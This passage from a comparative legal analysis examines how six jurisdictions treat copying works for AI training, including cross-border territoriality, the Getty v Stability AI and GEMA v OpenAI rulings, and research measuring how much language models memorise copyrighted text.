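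The most popular alternative among respondents was a focused exception, such as one for scientific research or for tools that detect harmful content online. It could let a company fine-tune a model on research papers to look for new medicines. The government suggested excluding models that generate competing works, and said that an exception focused on research would not cover general-purpose models, so a company could not rely on it to train a general-purpose chatbot. Fewer respondents supported a broad exception with compulsory payments to copyright owners, an approach India is considering.

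The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the impact assessment, predicts the direction of each option's effects but puts no monetary value on them:

- Under the existing law, licensing would grow, but copyright would remain a significant constraint on training general-purpose models in the UK.
- Compulsory licensing could increase owners' income, but AI companies might delay products or leave the British market.
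- The broad exception would help the AI sector most and could reduce investment in creative work.
- The effects of the opt-out on the creative industries were uncertain, for the reasons that had divided respondents.

Without amounts, ministers cannot tell whether one sector would gain more than the other would lose. The assessment values the creative industries at £146 billion in 2024 and the AI sector at about £12 billion, but the first figure includes £62 billion from IT, software and computer services, a category that contains much of the AI sector. The remaining creative industries are still about seven times as large as the AI sector. That gap is weak evidence for strict copyright, because an industry's size is a poor guide to how much a copyright exception would help or harm it.

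Officials knew of no frontier models (the most capable models) being trained in British data centres. British companies more often fine-tune foreign models on specialist data. The government thinks these companies are less able than large developers to do their copying abroad, so the narrow exception may hinder a British start-up more than it hinders OpenAI.

Since then, the government has mostly promised further work. Earlier in March, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2026) had published a report calling for a fair licensing market and for Britain to develop its own AI models. According to Wiggin's *AI, copyright and the creative industries*, the government replied to the committee that it has no preferred option and will not intervene in licensing at this stage.

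In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to Parliament, Phelan asked for the kind of disclosure duty that the Lords had wanted. The government replied on 27 August 2026 that it was still considering transparency, and that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were workable and would support creators, AI companies and the wider economy. In *AI and copyright* (2026), a House of Commons letter of 13 October, the committee chair Caroline Dinenage asked which minister was now responsible for the subject and when the government would publish the review of creators' control over their works that it had announced in March. British developers therefore do not know whether or when the exception will be widened.

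### The six laws side by side

The table compares the rules for copying works to train a model. Where a law treats companies and researchers differently, the table gives the rule for each.

| | EU | UK | Japan | Singapore | Israel | US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form of the rule | Statute | Statute | Statute, with non-binding guidance | Statute | Ministry opinion on fair use | Court standard (fair use) |
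| Can companies train without a licence? | Yes, unless the owner opts out | No | Yes | Yes | Usually, in the ministry's view | Sometimes |
| Does an opt-out count? | Yes, except against scientific research | No, but companies need a licence anyway | Not by itself | No | Not formally | Not formally |
| Must access be lawful? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No fixed rule | No fixed rule |
| Can a contract forbid mining? | Yes, except for scientific research | Yes, except for non-commercial research | Unsettled | No | Untested | Courts disagree |
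| Can the source be a pirated copy? | No | No | Yes, with more legal risk | Only if the developer did not know | Untested | Judges disagree |
| Certainty | Medium | High | Fairly high | Fairly high | Low | Low |

The last row rates how well a developer can predict whether its copying will be legal, not how much copying the law allows. British law gets the highest rating because it clearly does not allow commercial developers to copy works for training. Japanese and Singaporean statutes clearly cover commercial training, but there is some doubt about their outer limits.

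The EU gets a lower rating because the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on Article 4 and lawmakers may change the rules. Encompass' *Copyright Is becoming industrial policy* reports that the European Parliament passed a resolution in March 2026 in which it called the current rules inadequate for generative AI and asked for an additional licensing framework. The American rating could rise as appeals courts decide more cases. The UK government counted reports of more than 70 copyright cases about AI in American courts, most involving fair use. Israel has no such cases, so its rating may not change soon.

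### One company and three sources

Suppose a company is training a general-purpose chatbot that it intends to sell. It copies text from three sources:

- an open news site whose robots.txt file tells all AI crawlers to stay away
- a database of trade journals, to which the company subscribes under a contract that forbids mining
- a pirate library, which the company knows to be one

The company makes all its copies in one country, uses them only for training, and prevents the chatbot from reproducing the texts. The answers for each country would be:

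| Where it copies | News site | Subscription database | Pirate library |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Infringes | Probably infringes, and breaches the contract | Infringes, if the Court follows its Advocate General |
| UK | Infringes | Infringes, and breaches the contract | Infringes |
| Japan | Probably lawful | Probably no infringement; contract claim unsettled | Possibly lawful, but risky |
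| Singapore | Very probably lawful | Very probably lawful | Infringes |
| Israel | Probably lawful | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| US | Unsettled, with good arguments for the company | Unsettled | Unsettled |

In the EU, the news site's robots.txt entry removes its articles from the Article 4 exception. The entry changes nothing in the UK, where the company would have needed a licence even if the site had allowed crawlers.

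The UK government says the Japanese exception does not cover material that owners restrict with robots.txt. This overstates the Japanese guidance, which does not treat a robots.txt entry as an opt-out. The company should still check whether the news publisher sells its archive as training data, because the exception's proviso about harm to copyright owners might then apply.

In the US, the company could cite the rulings that favoured Anthropic and Meta on training. The publisher could claim lost licence fees, but American judges disagree about whether those count. In Israel, the company would rely on the ministry's opinion.

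The company has lawful access to the subscription database because it pays for it, so the outcome depends on the clause against mining. In Singapore the clause is void, though the company must still obey valid rules about access, such as a limit on how many people can use the account. In the EU the publisher can enforce the clause, which probably also works as an opt-out, because a recital in the directive lists contracts among the ways to reserve rights in works that are not publicly available online.

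In Japan, the proviso could block the copying if the publisher also sold a version of the database for analysis. Otherwise the exception probably covers the copies, and the publisher would have to sue for breach of contract. An American publisher could also sue for breach of contract, and its claim would be stronger than a website owner's because the company agreed to the terms. Its copyright claim would be strongest if the chatbot competed with the database, as Ross's search engine competed with Westlaw. In Israel, a judge would have to decide whether the copying was fair and whether the contract could forbid it.

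**The pirate library.** Of the six statutes, only Japan's leaves the exception open to a company that knows its source is illegal. The committee's warning about liability still applies, so the company would run a serious risk if its filters failed and the chatbot reproduced a pirated book. Singapore's exception excludes the company because it knows the source is illegal, but might still cover a competitor that bought the same files in a dataset without knowing where they came from.

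In the United States, the outcome could depend on which judge hears the case. A judge who followed Chhabria would probably favour the company, but one who followed Alsup might not, even though this company keeps no permanent library. An Israeli judge who looked to American decisions would find the same disagreement.

The company could not safely use all three sources in any of these countries. Singapore is the best place to use the first two, and Japan is the only place where a statute might protect its use of the third.

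EU and UK law give the same result for every source in the example because each owner has either refused permission or never had the chance to give it. If the news site had no opt-out, the company could copy it in the EU but would still infringe copyright in the UK. For a commercial developer, the two laws therefore differ in practice only over the part of the open web whose owners have not opted out.

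A university training the same model for non-commercial research would face nearly the same rules in both places. It could copy the news site despite the robots.txt entry and mine the database despite the contract, but it could not use the pirate library.

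## Whose copyright law applies when training happens abroad

A copyright owner who sues over a model trained in another country faces three separate questions, and can win on the first two and still lose on the third:

1. Jurisdiction: may this court hear a claim against this defendant?
2. Applicable law: which country's copyright law should the court use?
3. Territorial scope: does that law cover the acts the owner is complaining about?

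A court in one country can decide a case under another country's law. Lucasfilm, the company behind *Star Wars*, sued an English prop maker who had sold replica Stormtrooper helmets to American customers. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court found no infringement of copyright in the UK but allowed Lucasfilm to pursue a claim in England under US copyright law for the American sales.

### Finding a court

Within the EU, a copyright owner can sue a company in the member state where the company is based, and claim there for all its losses. The owner can also sue where the damage occurs. In *Pinckney* (2013) and *Hejduk* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a national court may hear a claim about online infringement if people in that country can access the content. But an owner who sues on this basis can claim only for damage in that country (Rosati, 2026, *How Anne Frank will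 (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*). Hejduk, an Austrian photographer, could therefore sue in Vienna over pictures on a German organisation's website, but only for her losses in Austria. If the defendant is based outside the EU, each member state mostly applies its own jurisdiction rules.

In November 2025, the Ontario Superior Court of Justice ruled that it could hear a suit against OpenAI by the *Toronto Star*, the *Globe and Mail*, the broadcaster CBC and other Canadian news publishers. OpenAI had argued that it did its crawling and training outside Canada. At that stage the publishers needed only an arguable case that the dispute was connected to Ontario, and the court accepted that OpenAI did business there. It also refused to leave the dispute to American courts.

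In this ruling, the judge decided only where the case could be heard, so OpenAI can still argue at trial that Canada's Copyright Act does not apply to copies on foreign servers. A 2004 Supreme Court of Canada decision about music sent over the internet helps the publishers. The court asked whether a transmission had a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, and said that the location of the sender, the server or the listener could each matter. But that case concerned transmission to an audience, and a copy that never leaves a foreign data centre has a weaker connection to Canada.

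### Article 8 of the Rome II Regulation

Once an EU court has jurisdiction, it chooses the applicable law under the Rome II Regulation, which covers civil claims that do not arise from a contract. For copyright, Article 8(1) selects "the law of the country for which protection is claimed". Rosati compares this rule to a similar one in the Berne Convention.

Under Rome II, a court applies the law of the country for which protection is claimed, which is not necessarily the country where the court sits. If a publisher asks a Hungarian court to protect its rights in Hungary, the court applies Hungarian law. If the publisher asks the same court to protect its rights in the United States, the court applies US law, including fair use, even though the United States is not a member state. The parties cannot agree on a different law, so a choice-of-law clause in a developer's terms of use does not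 change which law governs infringement claims.

An owner can therefore choose the law by choosing which country's rights to assert, but those rights cover only acts in that country. Suppose the dolphin article's publisher asserts its Hungarian rights against a developer that copied the article only in Japan. The court can hear the case and will apply Hungarian law, but the claim over training will fail on the merits because the developer made no copy in Hungary. If the publisher asserts its Japanese rights instead, those rights cover the copying, but the developer can rely on Japan's exception.

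Like Company has even less choice, because it relies only on the EU's press publishers' right, which has no equivalent in the United States. If Google trained Gemini there, Like Company could not solve its territorial problem by asking the Hungarian court to apply American law.

### The argument over Acacia

Preiss (2026) reported that the judges at the Like Company hearing on 10 March 2026 asked whether Google's training abroad escaped EU copyright rules. *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes the exchange, in which Advocate General Szpunar made the most surprising suggestion.

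Szpunar asked Google about the argument that Rome II leads to the law of the country where the training took place. Google's lawyer said the company accepted Hungarian law as the applicable law, since Like Company was seeking protection in Hungary, but did not accept that it covered training elsewhere. In Google's view, a court has to examine each act separately, so Hungarian law might cover the chatbot's answers but not the training.

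Szpunar replied that, to work out where the damage occurred, a court might have to consider everything that led to the infringement. He cited *Acacia*, a case about designs for car wheels, and compared training to printing a book without permission in one country and distributing it in another. If a court treated training and output as one course of conduct, a developer could no longer defend the training simply by showing that it happened abroad.

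Google objected that copyright consists of several rights, such as reproduction and distribution, which a court must analyse separately. It cited *Austro-Mechana*, in which the Court of Justice analysed the separate acts involved in cloud storage. Szpunar answered that the case was not comparable because it was about private copying.

*Acacia* is not an obvious basis for Szpunar's suggestion either. BMW owned an EU-wide design right in a wheel rim and sued Acacia, an Italian manufacturer, over sales in Germany. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that a German court hearing a claim limited to Germany should apply German law to related matters such as damages. The idea of assessing a defendant's conduct as a whole comes from *Nintendo* (2017), a case about game-console accessories sold in several member states, in which the Court told judges to look for the place where the infringing conduct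 began.

Both cases applied Article 8(2) of Rome II, which covers EU-wide rights. An EU-wide design is a single right, and EU legislation leaves some matters to national law, so a judge may have to choose one country's law to fill the gaps. Copyright does not have this problem because the owner has a separate right in each country. Assessing the conduct as a whole could also hurt the publishers it is meant to help, because a court that followed *Nintendo* and looked for where the conduct began might well apply the law of the country where the developer scraped or trained.

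The book comparison does not require a single assessment either. If someone prints a book in one country and sells it in another, the author can sue over the sales under the second country's law, even if that law does not cover the printing. Similarly, if a chatbot reproduces an article for readers in Hungary, the publisher can base its claim on the answers alone. Assessing the training and the answers together matters mainly when the answers do not infringe by themselves, for instance because they repeat only facts.

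Guadamuz agrees with Google, and considers its position consistent with the London case in which Getty dropped its training claim for lack of evidence of training in the UK. Guadamuz is also a co-author of Bonadio's study of the Like Company case, which lists Google as a funder. The post makes three main arguments:

- A model is a different product from the works used to train it and contains no copies of them as such. A better comparison is a person who reads a book in one country and recites or summarises it in another.
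- The training copies may have been lawful where the developer made them.
- A chatbot that fetches live web pages may produce an answer that has nothing to do with its training.

The first argument is the weakest. Experts disagree about whether models contain copies, and a model that has memorised an article is more like Szpunar's printed book than like a reader with an imperfect memory. The third argument is especially strong here because Gemini can fetch articles from the web.

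The second argument against a combined assessment is that a developer could copy works in Japan, in line with Japanese law, and later find that a Hungarian court counted those copies against it because Hungarians used its chatbot. To be safe, developers would have to follow the strictest law of any country where they might have users. Some people would welcome that, since a developer can otherwise avoid Europe's opt-outs by renting servers elsewhere. But a legislature can close that gap openly by attaching conditions to the sale of models. I think Google's reading of current copyright law is the better one.

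### What the opinion settles

In the opinion of November 2026, Szpunar found that the press publishers' right can apply to the chatbot's answers without breaching the principle of territoriality. Szpunar addressed training outside the EU separately, among the hypothetical questions. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not mention training abroad in its press release about the opinion.

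Szpunar discussed training and answers separately, which is closer to Google's approach than to the single assessment he had suggested in March. This is only weak evidence that he changed his mind, because the Hungarian court had already divided its questions that way. If the judges leave the training questions unanswered, they will not have to address training abroad.

### When does an online act take place in a country?

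Even if EU law does not cover the training, a court still has to decide whether the chatbot's answers count as acts in a particular member state. A case about Anne Frank's diary raises the same issue for websites. The work is under copyright in the Netherlands until 2037, but protection ended in most other EU countries in 2016 (Veliscu, 2026, *Anne Frank Fonds Case*). A group of non-profit organisations published a scholarly edition online and used geo-blocking, which refuses visitors whose connection appears to come from a particular country, to keep out readers in the Netherlands. Visitors also had to declare that they were in a country where the work was free of copyright. The owner of the Dutch copyright sued because people in the Netherlands could still reach the edition with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be elsewhere.

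The Dutch Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the organisations were communicating the work to the public in the Netherlands. On 15 January 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos advised that a website can do this without being aimed at Dutch readers, but that a publisher that uses adequate geo-blocking is not responsible for people who get around it with a VPN. He reasoned that otherwise every online publication would be worldwide and geo-blocking would be useless.

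Rosati notes that the Court had often used a different test, known as targeting, for trade marks, databases and the distribution of copyrighted goods. This test requires the owner to show that the defendant was addressing people in the country. In *Donner*, the Court considered a website's language, the company's advertising and its cooperation with a delivery service. Rantos's approach is based on accessibility. Szpunar had supported a similar approach in an earlier case about streaming television, which ended without a judgment.

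Accessibility would be easier for a copyright owner to prove when suing an AI company. It would also give the owner more choice of where to sue, which can be valuable because remedies differ between member states. Some national courts regularly grant EU-wide injunctions, while others never do. Rosati argues that if a chatbot reproduced works it was trained on, their owners could sue wherever people can access that content, regardless of where the developer trained the model or keeps its servers.

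A test based on accessibility would make it easier to sue over output that reproduces protected material, such as memorised articles, but it would not bring training in another country under Hungarian or Dutch law. Rantos was interpreting the right to communicate a work to the public, and copying an article onto a training server does not communicate it to anyone.

Rantos's approach also lets developers avoid a strict country's copyright law if they are willing to block users there. Veliscu criticises the opinion for not explaining how thorough the geo-blocking has to be. A company could check only a user's internet address, or also payment details and language settings. A chatbot provider that blocked German internet addresses but kept charging German credit cards would have trouble arguing that it had left the German market.

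### American law and the first infringing act

US courts presume that Congress did not intend its laws, including the Copyright Act, to apply abroad. If a developer makes every copy outside the United States, those copies do not infringe US copyright, even if the works are American.

US copyright law probably does not cover training copies made abroad just because a developer ordered them from California. In *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe* (1994), a dispute over foreign video releases of the Beatles film *Yellow Submarine*, the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that authorising copying abroad does not infringe if the copying happens entirely abroad. Some trial judges in other parts of the US have disagreed, so a developer with offices there has slightly less protection.

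The predicate act doctrine is an important exception. If someone first infringes in the United States and then exploits that copy abroad, the copyright owner can claim the foreign profits too. In a 1939 case, the Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer studio had based a film on a play without permission. The appeals court in New York allowed the playwrights to claim profits from foreign cinemas because the studio had made the film's negatives in the United States.

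Later decisions limited what owners can recover. In one case, news organisations made copies in New York of footage of the 1992 Los Angeles riots and sent them to Europe and Africa. An appeals court held that the footage's owner could claim the profits the infringers made abroad but not its own losses there.

The exception matters to a company that scrapes in the United States and trains elsewhere. If its American copies infringed, a copyright owner could try to claim part of the profits from the model's worldwide sales. The owner would still have to connect those profits to the American copies, which is harder for a model trained on millions of works than for a film based on one play. If the American copies were fair use, the exception does not apply, because there was no infringing act in the United States.

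American law also covers some online acts that begin abroad. In *Spanski v. Telewizja Polska* (2018), an appeals court held that a Polish broadcaster infringed US copyright by streaming 51 television episodes from Poland to American viewers. A foreign chatbot that displays protected text to Americans might therefore infringe in the United States, although *Spanski* concerned the right to publicly perform complete programmes. Rantos proposed a similar result for Dutch readers. In both places, moving servers abroad does not necessarily protect a company from claims over what it shows to local users.

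### One travel guide in four countries

Suppose a German publisher has a free guide to Lake Constance on its website and validly opts out of AI training in its robots.txt file. A Texan company runs a crawler on a rented server in Ireland and saves the guide there. The company then moves the file to storage in Singapore, downloads it to a computing cluster in Texas and trains a chatbot. The model stays on servers in Texas, and people in Germany use the chatbot online.

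| Act | Place | Law that covers it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scraping | Ireland | Irish law, which implements the EU exception | Infringes because of the opt-out |
| Storage | Singapore | Singapore's Copyright Act | Probably lawful, with a doubt about the source |
| Training | Texas | US law | Unsettled, with good fair use arguments |
| Answers to users | Germany | German law | Depends on whether they reproduce protected text |

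The company might argue that the Irish copy falls under an EU exception for some short-lived technical copies. That would be difficult if the server kept the page until someone transferred it to Singapore. The publisher could sue in Ireland, where the copying occurred, but might recover little more than a licence fee for one travel guide. It could also ask for an order against further scraping, but that would come too late to keep this guide out of the model.

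In Singapore, the opt-out has no effect, but the publisher could argue that the Irish file was an infringing copy and that the company knew it, which would generally rule out Singapore's exception. The company would answer that the same scraping would have been lawful in Singapore, so the outcome may depend on which country's law a Singaporean judge used to assess the Irish file. The company could also lose the exception if a separate Singaporean subsidiary owned the stored copies and sent them to its Texan parent, since that might count as supplying them to another person, which the exception mostly forbids.

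**Texas.** The company downloaded the file and made the training copies in the United States, so an American judge would apply US copyright law, including fair use. The publisher could sue the company in its home state. It could also seek profits from German subscriptions under the predicate act doctrine, but only if the training was infringement and not fair use.

The publisher could ask the Texan court to decide the Irish claim as well. American courts sometimes hear claims under foreign copyright law. In 1998, an appeals court let a music publisher sue Disney in New York over foreign video sales of *Fantasia*, although the claims involved the laws of at least 18 other countries. A Texan judge might still decide that an Irish court is better placed to hear a claim about one Irish copy.

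The publisher can sue at home in Germany over the chatbot's answers and ask for protection under German law. It has no claim if the chatbot tells a user when the ferry leaves, because that is a fact. If the chatbot reproduces several paragraphs of the guide, the publisher has a good case, and it is no defense that the company trained the model in Texas.

The company might blame the user who asked for the text. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar considers the provider responsible under the press publishers' right if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. A travel guide may not be a press publication, so a German court would have to decide whether to apply the same reasoning to copyright.

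If German judges combined training and output as Szpunar suggested at the hearing, the publisher might win even if the chatbot's answers contained only facts. On the more conventional approach, German law does not cover the copies in Texas, and the publisher's clearest claim is over the crawler in Ireland. The company could have avoided that claim, and removed the doubt about the Irish file, by running the crawler in Singapore. The publisher would still have had the same German claim if the chatbot reproduced the guide.

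## Whether a trained model is itself an infringing copy

In the travel guide example, the Texan company kept its model in Texas, so German law covered only the answers that people in Germany received. Suppose the company copies the model's weights to a data centre in Frankfurt to make the chatbot faster. This makes a new copy of the guide in Germany, where American fair use is no defence, but only if the weights contain the guide. Training abroad therefore protects a developer much better if courts decide that models do not contain the works they were trained on.

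Two European courts ruled on this question within a week of each other in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. A Munich court held that two of OpenAI's language models contained copies of nine song lyrics.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty accused Stability AI, an English company, of scraping millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. Stability AI acknowledged that it had downloaded its training images to Amazon's cloud storage and that the processors made temporary copies of them during training, but those computers were outside the UK. According to the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty accepted near the end of the trial that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claim about training. It also dropped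 a claim about the model's output because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images.

In December 2025, Joanna Smith, the judge in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), dismissed the claims Getty had abandoned. She insisted that the order say Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest a court had decided them. No English court has therefore ruled on whether unlicensed training infringes copyright. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes from the case that AI companies can train abroad without being subject to UK copyright law.

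Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned imports. Under UK law, a business infringes copyright if it imports or distributes an "infringing copy" and knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The rule stops a printer from pirating books in a country with weak copyright law and shipping them to the UK. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) describes Getty's use of the rule against an AI model as a novel attempt to overcome the territorial limits of copyright.

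Getty argued that the weights were an article, and that making them had involved copying its photographs. It said the same training would have infringed copyright if done in the UK, so the weights became an infringing copy when someone downloaded them there. Getty did not claim that the model contained any of its photographs. Its theory would have covered every photograph in the training data without proof that the model had memorised any of them.

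Smith held that an electronic copy in cloud storage can be an article, rejecting Stability AI's argument that only a physical object can be one. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", and English courts generally read statutes in light of later technology. She also reasoned that if only physical objects counted, authors would have no protection against people who trade in purely electronic copies.

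Stability AI's other defence succeeded. Smith held that an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work, at least for a moment. She relied on *Sony v Ball* (2004), in which a memory chip counted as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second it held Sony's data. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a photograph, and she called them "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

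An expert witness compared the LAION-5B dataset, which takes up about 220 terabytes, with the weights of the early versions of Stable Diffusion, which take up 3.44 gigabytes. That leaves less than one byte for each of the dataset's roughly five billion images, so the model cannot have stored them all. It could still have stored a few, since a thousand compressed photographs of 50 kilobytes each would fill less than 2% of the file. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce near-identical copies of training images, probably because those images appear many times in the data. Smith did not have to decide what that meant for copyright, because there was no evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's works.

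Getty's reading has some support in the wording of the Act, under which the test is whether the "making" of the article would have infringed. Smith answered that the relevant act is producing the file that enters the country, not the learning process before it. Her interpretation avoids some odd results. Under Getty's, if a chef abroad photocopied a hundred cookbooks without permission and then wrote a new one in her own words, the new book could be an infringing copy in Britain.

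Getty argued that Parliament wanted the rule to stop people from infringing abroad and importing the results. Smith replied that Parliament could not have meant to include a model that is not an infringing copy. This reply is less convincing because it assumes the answer to the question in dispute. Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026) also questions parts of her interpretation.

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the case a pure question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Getty argues on appeal that an article can be an infringing copy even if it never contained an actual copy, according to Tobitt (2025) in Press Gazette. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the case was about to go before the Court of Appeal. Until that court rules, Smith's interpretation is the starting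 point for other English judges. The appeal cannot settle whether training infringes, because Getty gave up that claim.

Few copyright owners could afford to bring such a case. By December 2025 each side had spent more than £7 million, according to *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025). That sum included the cost of Getty's trade mark claim, which partly succeeded because some generated images carried versions of its watermarks.

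### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, a German collecting society, manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers. It sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics.

GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and then asked for the chorus or a verse. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o without web search, so the answers had to come from the weights. Some tests used custom chatbots that were told they were experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them in full. Those tests were slightly less like ordinary use, but the instruction contained none of the lyrics.

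The chatbot returned the lyrics with some changes. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judgment of 11 November, the court reasoned in three steps:

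1. If a simple prompt produces the lyrics, a comparison with the original can prove that the model has memorised them.
2. Memorised lyrics are a copy because the weights fix them in physical form and a person can perceive them indirectly, by prompting the model.
3. The owner does not have to identify which weights hold the lyrics, and it does not matter that training has broken them up into numbers.

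According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court left open how memorisation works in detail. An MP3 file helps to show why it could. The file is a copy because software can turn its numbers into the song, even though nobody can find the chorus by reading them.

The comparison is imperfect because an MP3 player produces the same song every time, while a chatbot's answers vary. GEMA argued that the variation comes from software outside the model. The model calculates the same probabilities each time it receives the same text, and the software then chooses the next token partly at random.

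OpenAI relied on Germany's version of the EU's text and data mining exception. The court accepted that this exception covers copies made to assemble training data. Förster (2026), a law professor, notes that those copies were not in dispute, because GEMA had sued only over copies in the model and its output. The court held that the exception did not cover the memorised lyrics. CMS, a law firm, explains that the exception is for extracting abstract information from works, whereas the training had incorporated the lyrics themselves. The court also refused to infer the copyright owners' consent, because memorisation is not a normal or expected use of a song.

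This is a good reason not to apply the exception to a finished model that still contains the lyrics. Article 4 of the EU directive lets a developer keep its copies only as long as they are needed for mining, and a chatbot can keep producing the lyrics long after training ends. GEMA had opted out on its website, but on this reasoning a copyright owner who never opted out could bring the same claim.

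The court's broader statement is harder to defend. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, summarises it as excluding training from the exception altogether. Advocate General Szpunar has since advised that Article 4 generally permits training. An appeal court could agree with Szpunar about training and still rule for GEMA on memorised lyrics.

Developers cannot know in advance which works a model will memorise, so a developer could obey every condition of Article 4 and still discover afterwards that its model infringes. Japan's expert committee was more forgiving of accidental memorisation when it considered the copies developers make for training.

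The court held OpenAI responsible for the chatbot's answers too. It accepted that responsibility could shift to a user who deliberately provokes an infringing answer, but not to one who asks a simple question about a song's lyrics. It ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics in its models and answers or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI must also disclose its relevant revenue and pay damages that the court has yet to calculate. The law firm summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

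OpenAI served the models from several places in Europe, including one in Germany. GEMA could therefore sue over the copies of the weights on German servers without showing where OpenAI had trained the models.

### How far the two rulings conflict

| | Getty v Stability AI | GEMA v OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of model | Image generator | Language models |
| Works | Millions of photographs | Nine song lyrics |
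| Evidence of memorisation | None for Getty's works | Lyrics produced in response to simple prompts |
| Main claim about the model | Making it involved infringing copies | It contains copies |
| Local act | Downloads in the UK | Storage on servers in Germany |
| Result | Not an infringing copy | An infringing copy of the lyrics |

The two courts reached different results mostly because they had different evidence. Getty would probably have lost in Munich too on the same evidence, because it could not show that the model had memorised any of its photographs. GEMA would have had a much better case in London than Getty did, because Smith required an infringing copy to contain the work, and GEMA had evidence that OpenAI's models did. Smith also read the British definition of copying broadly enough to cover new ways of storing works.

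Getty and GEMA made different claims because they sued under different statutes. Under British law, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, so Getty could argue that a model containing no copies was still infringing. GEMA relied on the ordinary right of reproduction, which requires a copy, and it had evidence of one.

The courts described training differently. Smith described a model as learning patterns, while the Munich court held that lyrics can remain fixed in a model even after training has turned them into parameters. Smith's description rested on expert evidence about Stable Diffusion, and those experts accepted that a network can both learn general patterns and memorise individual works. An English judge might still reject a claim like GEMA's by taking her description as true of every model.

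American courts have not settled the question. Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models held compressed copies of books. According to Taylor Wessing, Judge Chhabria considered memorisation in the Meta case only as a possible source of market harm and did not analyse whether the weights were copies.

### How much models memorise

Researchers can measure memorisation more precisely than GEMA's lawyers did. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They gave a model a short passage from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with the exact words of the original, then repeated the test further along the book. They could calculate this probability without waiting for the model to produce the words because its weights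 were public.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a passage of 50 tokens, which is roughly 35 to 40 English words, this gives:

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole passage |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | About 61% |
| 90% | About 0.5% |
| 50% | About one in a quadrillion |

A model that merely writes fluent English will almost never produce 50 particular tokens in a row, so a high probability for a long, distinctive passage is strong evidence that the model has memorised it. The table also shows why a few failed prompts are only weak evidence that it hasn't. A passage with a 0.5% chance of appearing each time will almost certainly not appear in response to one prompt, but it has about a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 200 prompts.

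The amount memorised varied between models and between books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books so extensively that long parts of them were straightforward to extract. This is compatible with the evidence in Kadrey v. Meta, where prompts extracted very little of the thirteen authors' books, because a model can memorise one author's novel and almost nothing of another's.

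The same researchers also extracted long parts of copyrighted books from four models that companies offer to the public and try to stop from repeating protected text. The experiment shows that a chatbot may still have books in its weights even if it does not normally repeat them. Because the researchers were trying to extract the text, they did not measure how often ordinary users see it.

Models are most likely to memorise works that appear many times in their training data. Popular song lyrics are on hundreds of websites, which made them a favourable test case for GEMA. The dolphin article appeared on one local news site, and a model trained on it may have kept none of its wording. If courts everywhere adopted the Munich court's reasoning, the owners of famous works would gain a strong claim against models trained abroad, but most other owners would gain little.

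### Is a memorised work a copy?

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a specific enough pattern in a model's weights is the text itself. If so, the same weights can be a copy of one song and not of another. The Munich court took the same approach to the nine lyrics.

Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that courts mistake training for copying in rulings like Munich's. Guadamuz also treats a model as a different product from the works it learned from. The strongest support for this position is that developers adjust weights to predict language in general and don't set aside any part of the model for a particular song. Memorisation is usually an accident that developers try to avoid.

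But copyright law does not usually excuse a copy because nobody wanted it or because it is hard to locate. The better objection is that the output may depend heavily on the prompt. If a user types in most of a poem and the model supplies the last line, the output is weak evidence of what the weights contain. The less a prompt reveals about a work, the stronger the evidence that the rest of the text came from the model. GEMA's questions gave little more than the songs' titles.

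Neither view specifies how likely a model must be to reproduce a work before its weights count as a copy. The Munich test is easy to apply to a model that produces a verse on almost every request but harder to apply to one that does so once in ten thousand attempts, and the court did not need to set a minimum probability. The reproduced text may not have to be long in the EU, where an eleven-word extract can be protected if it is original enough.

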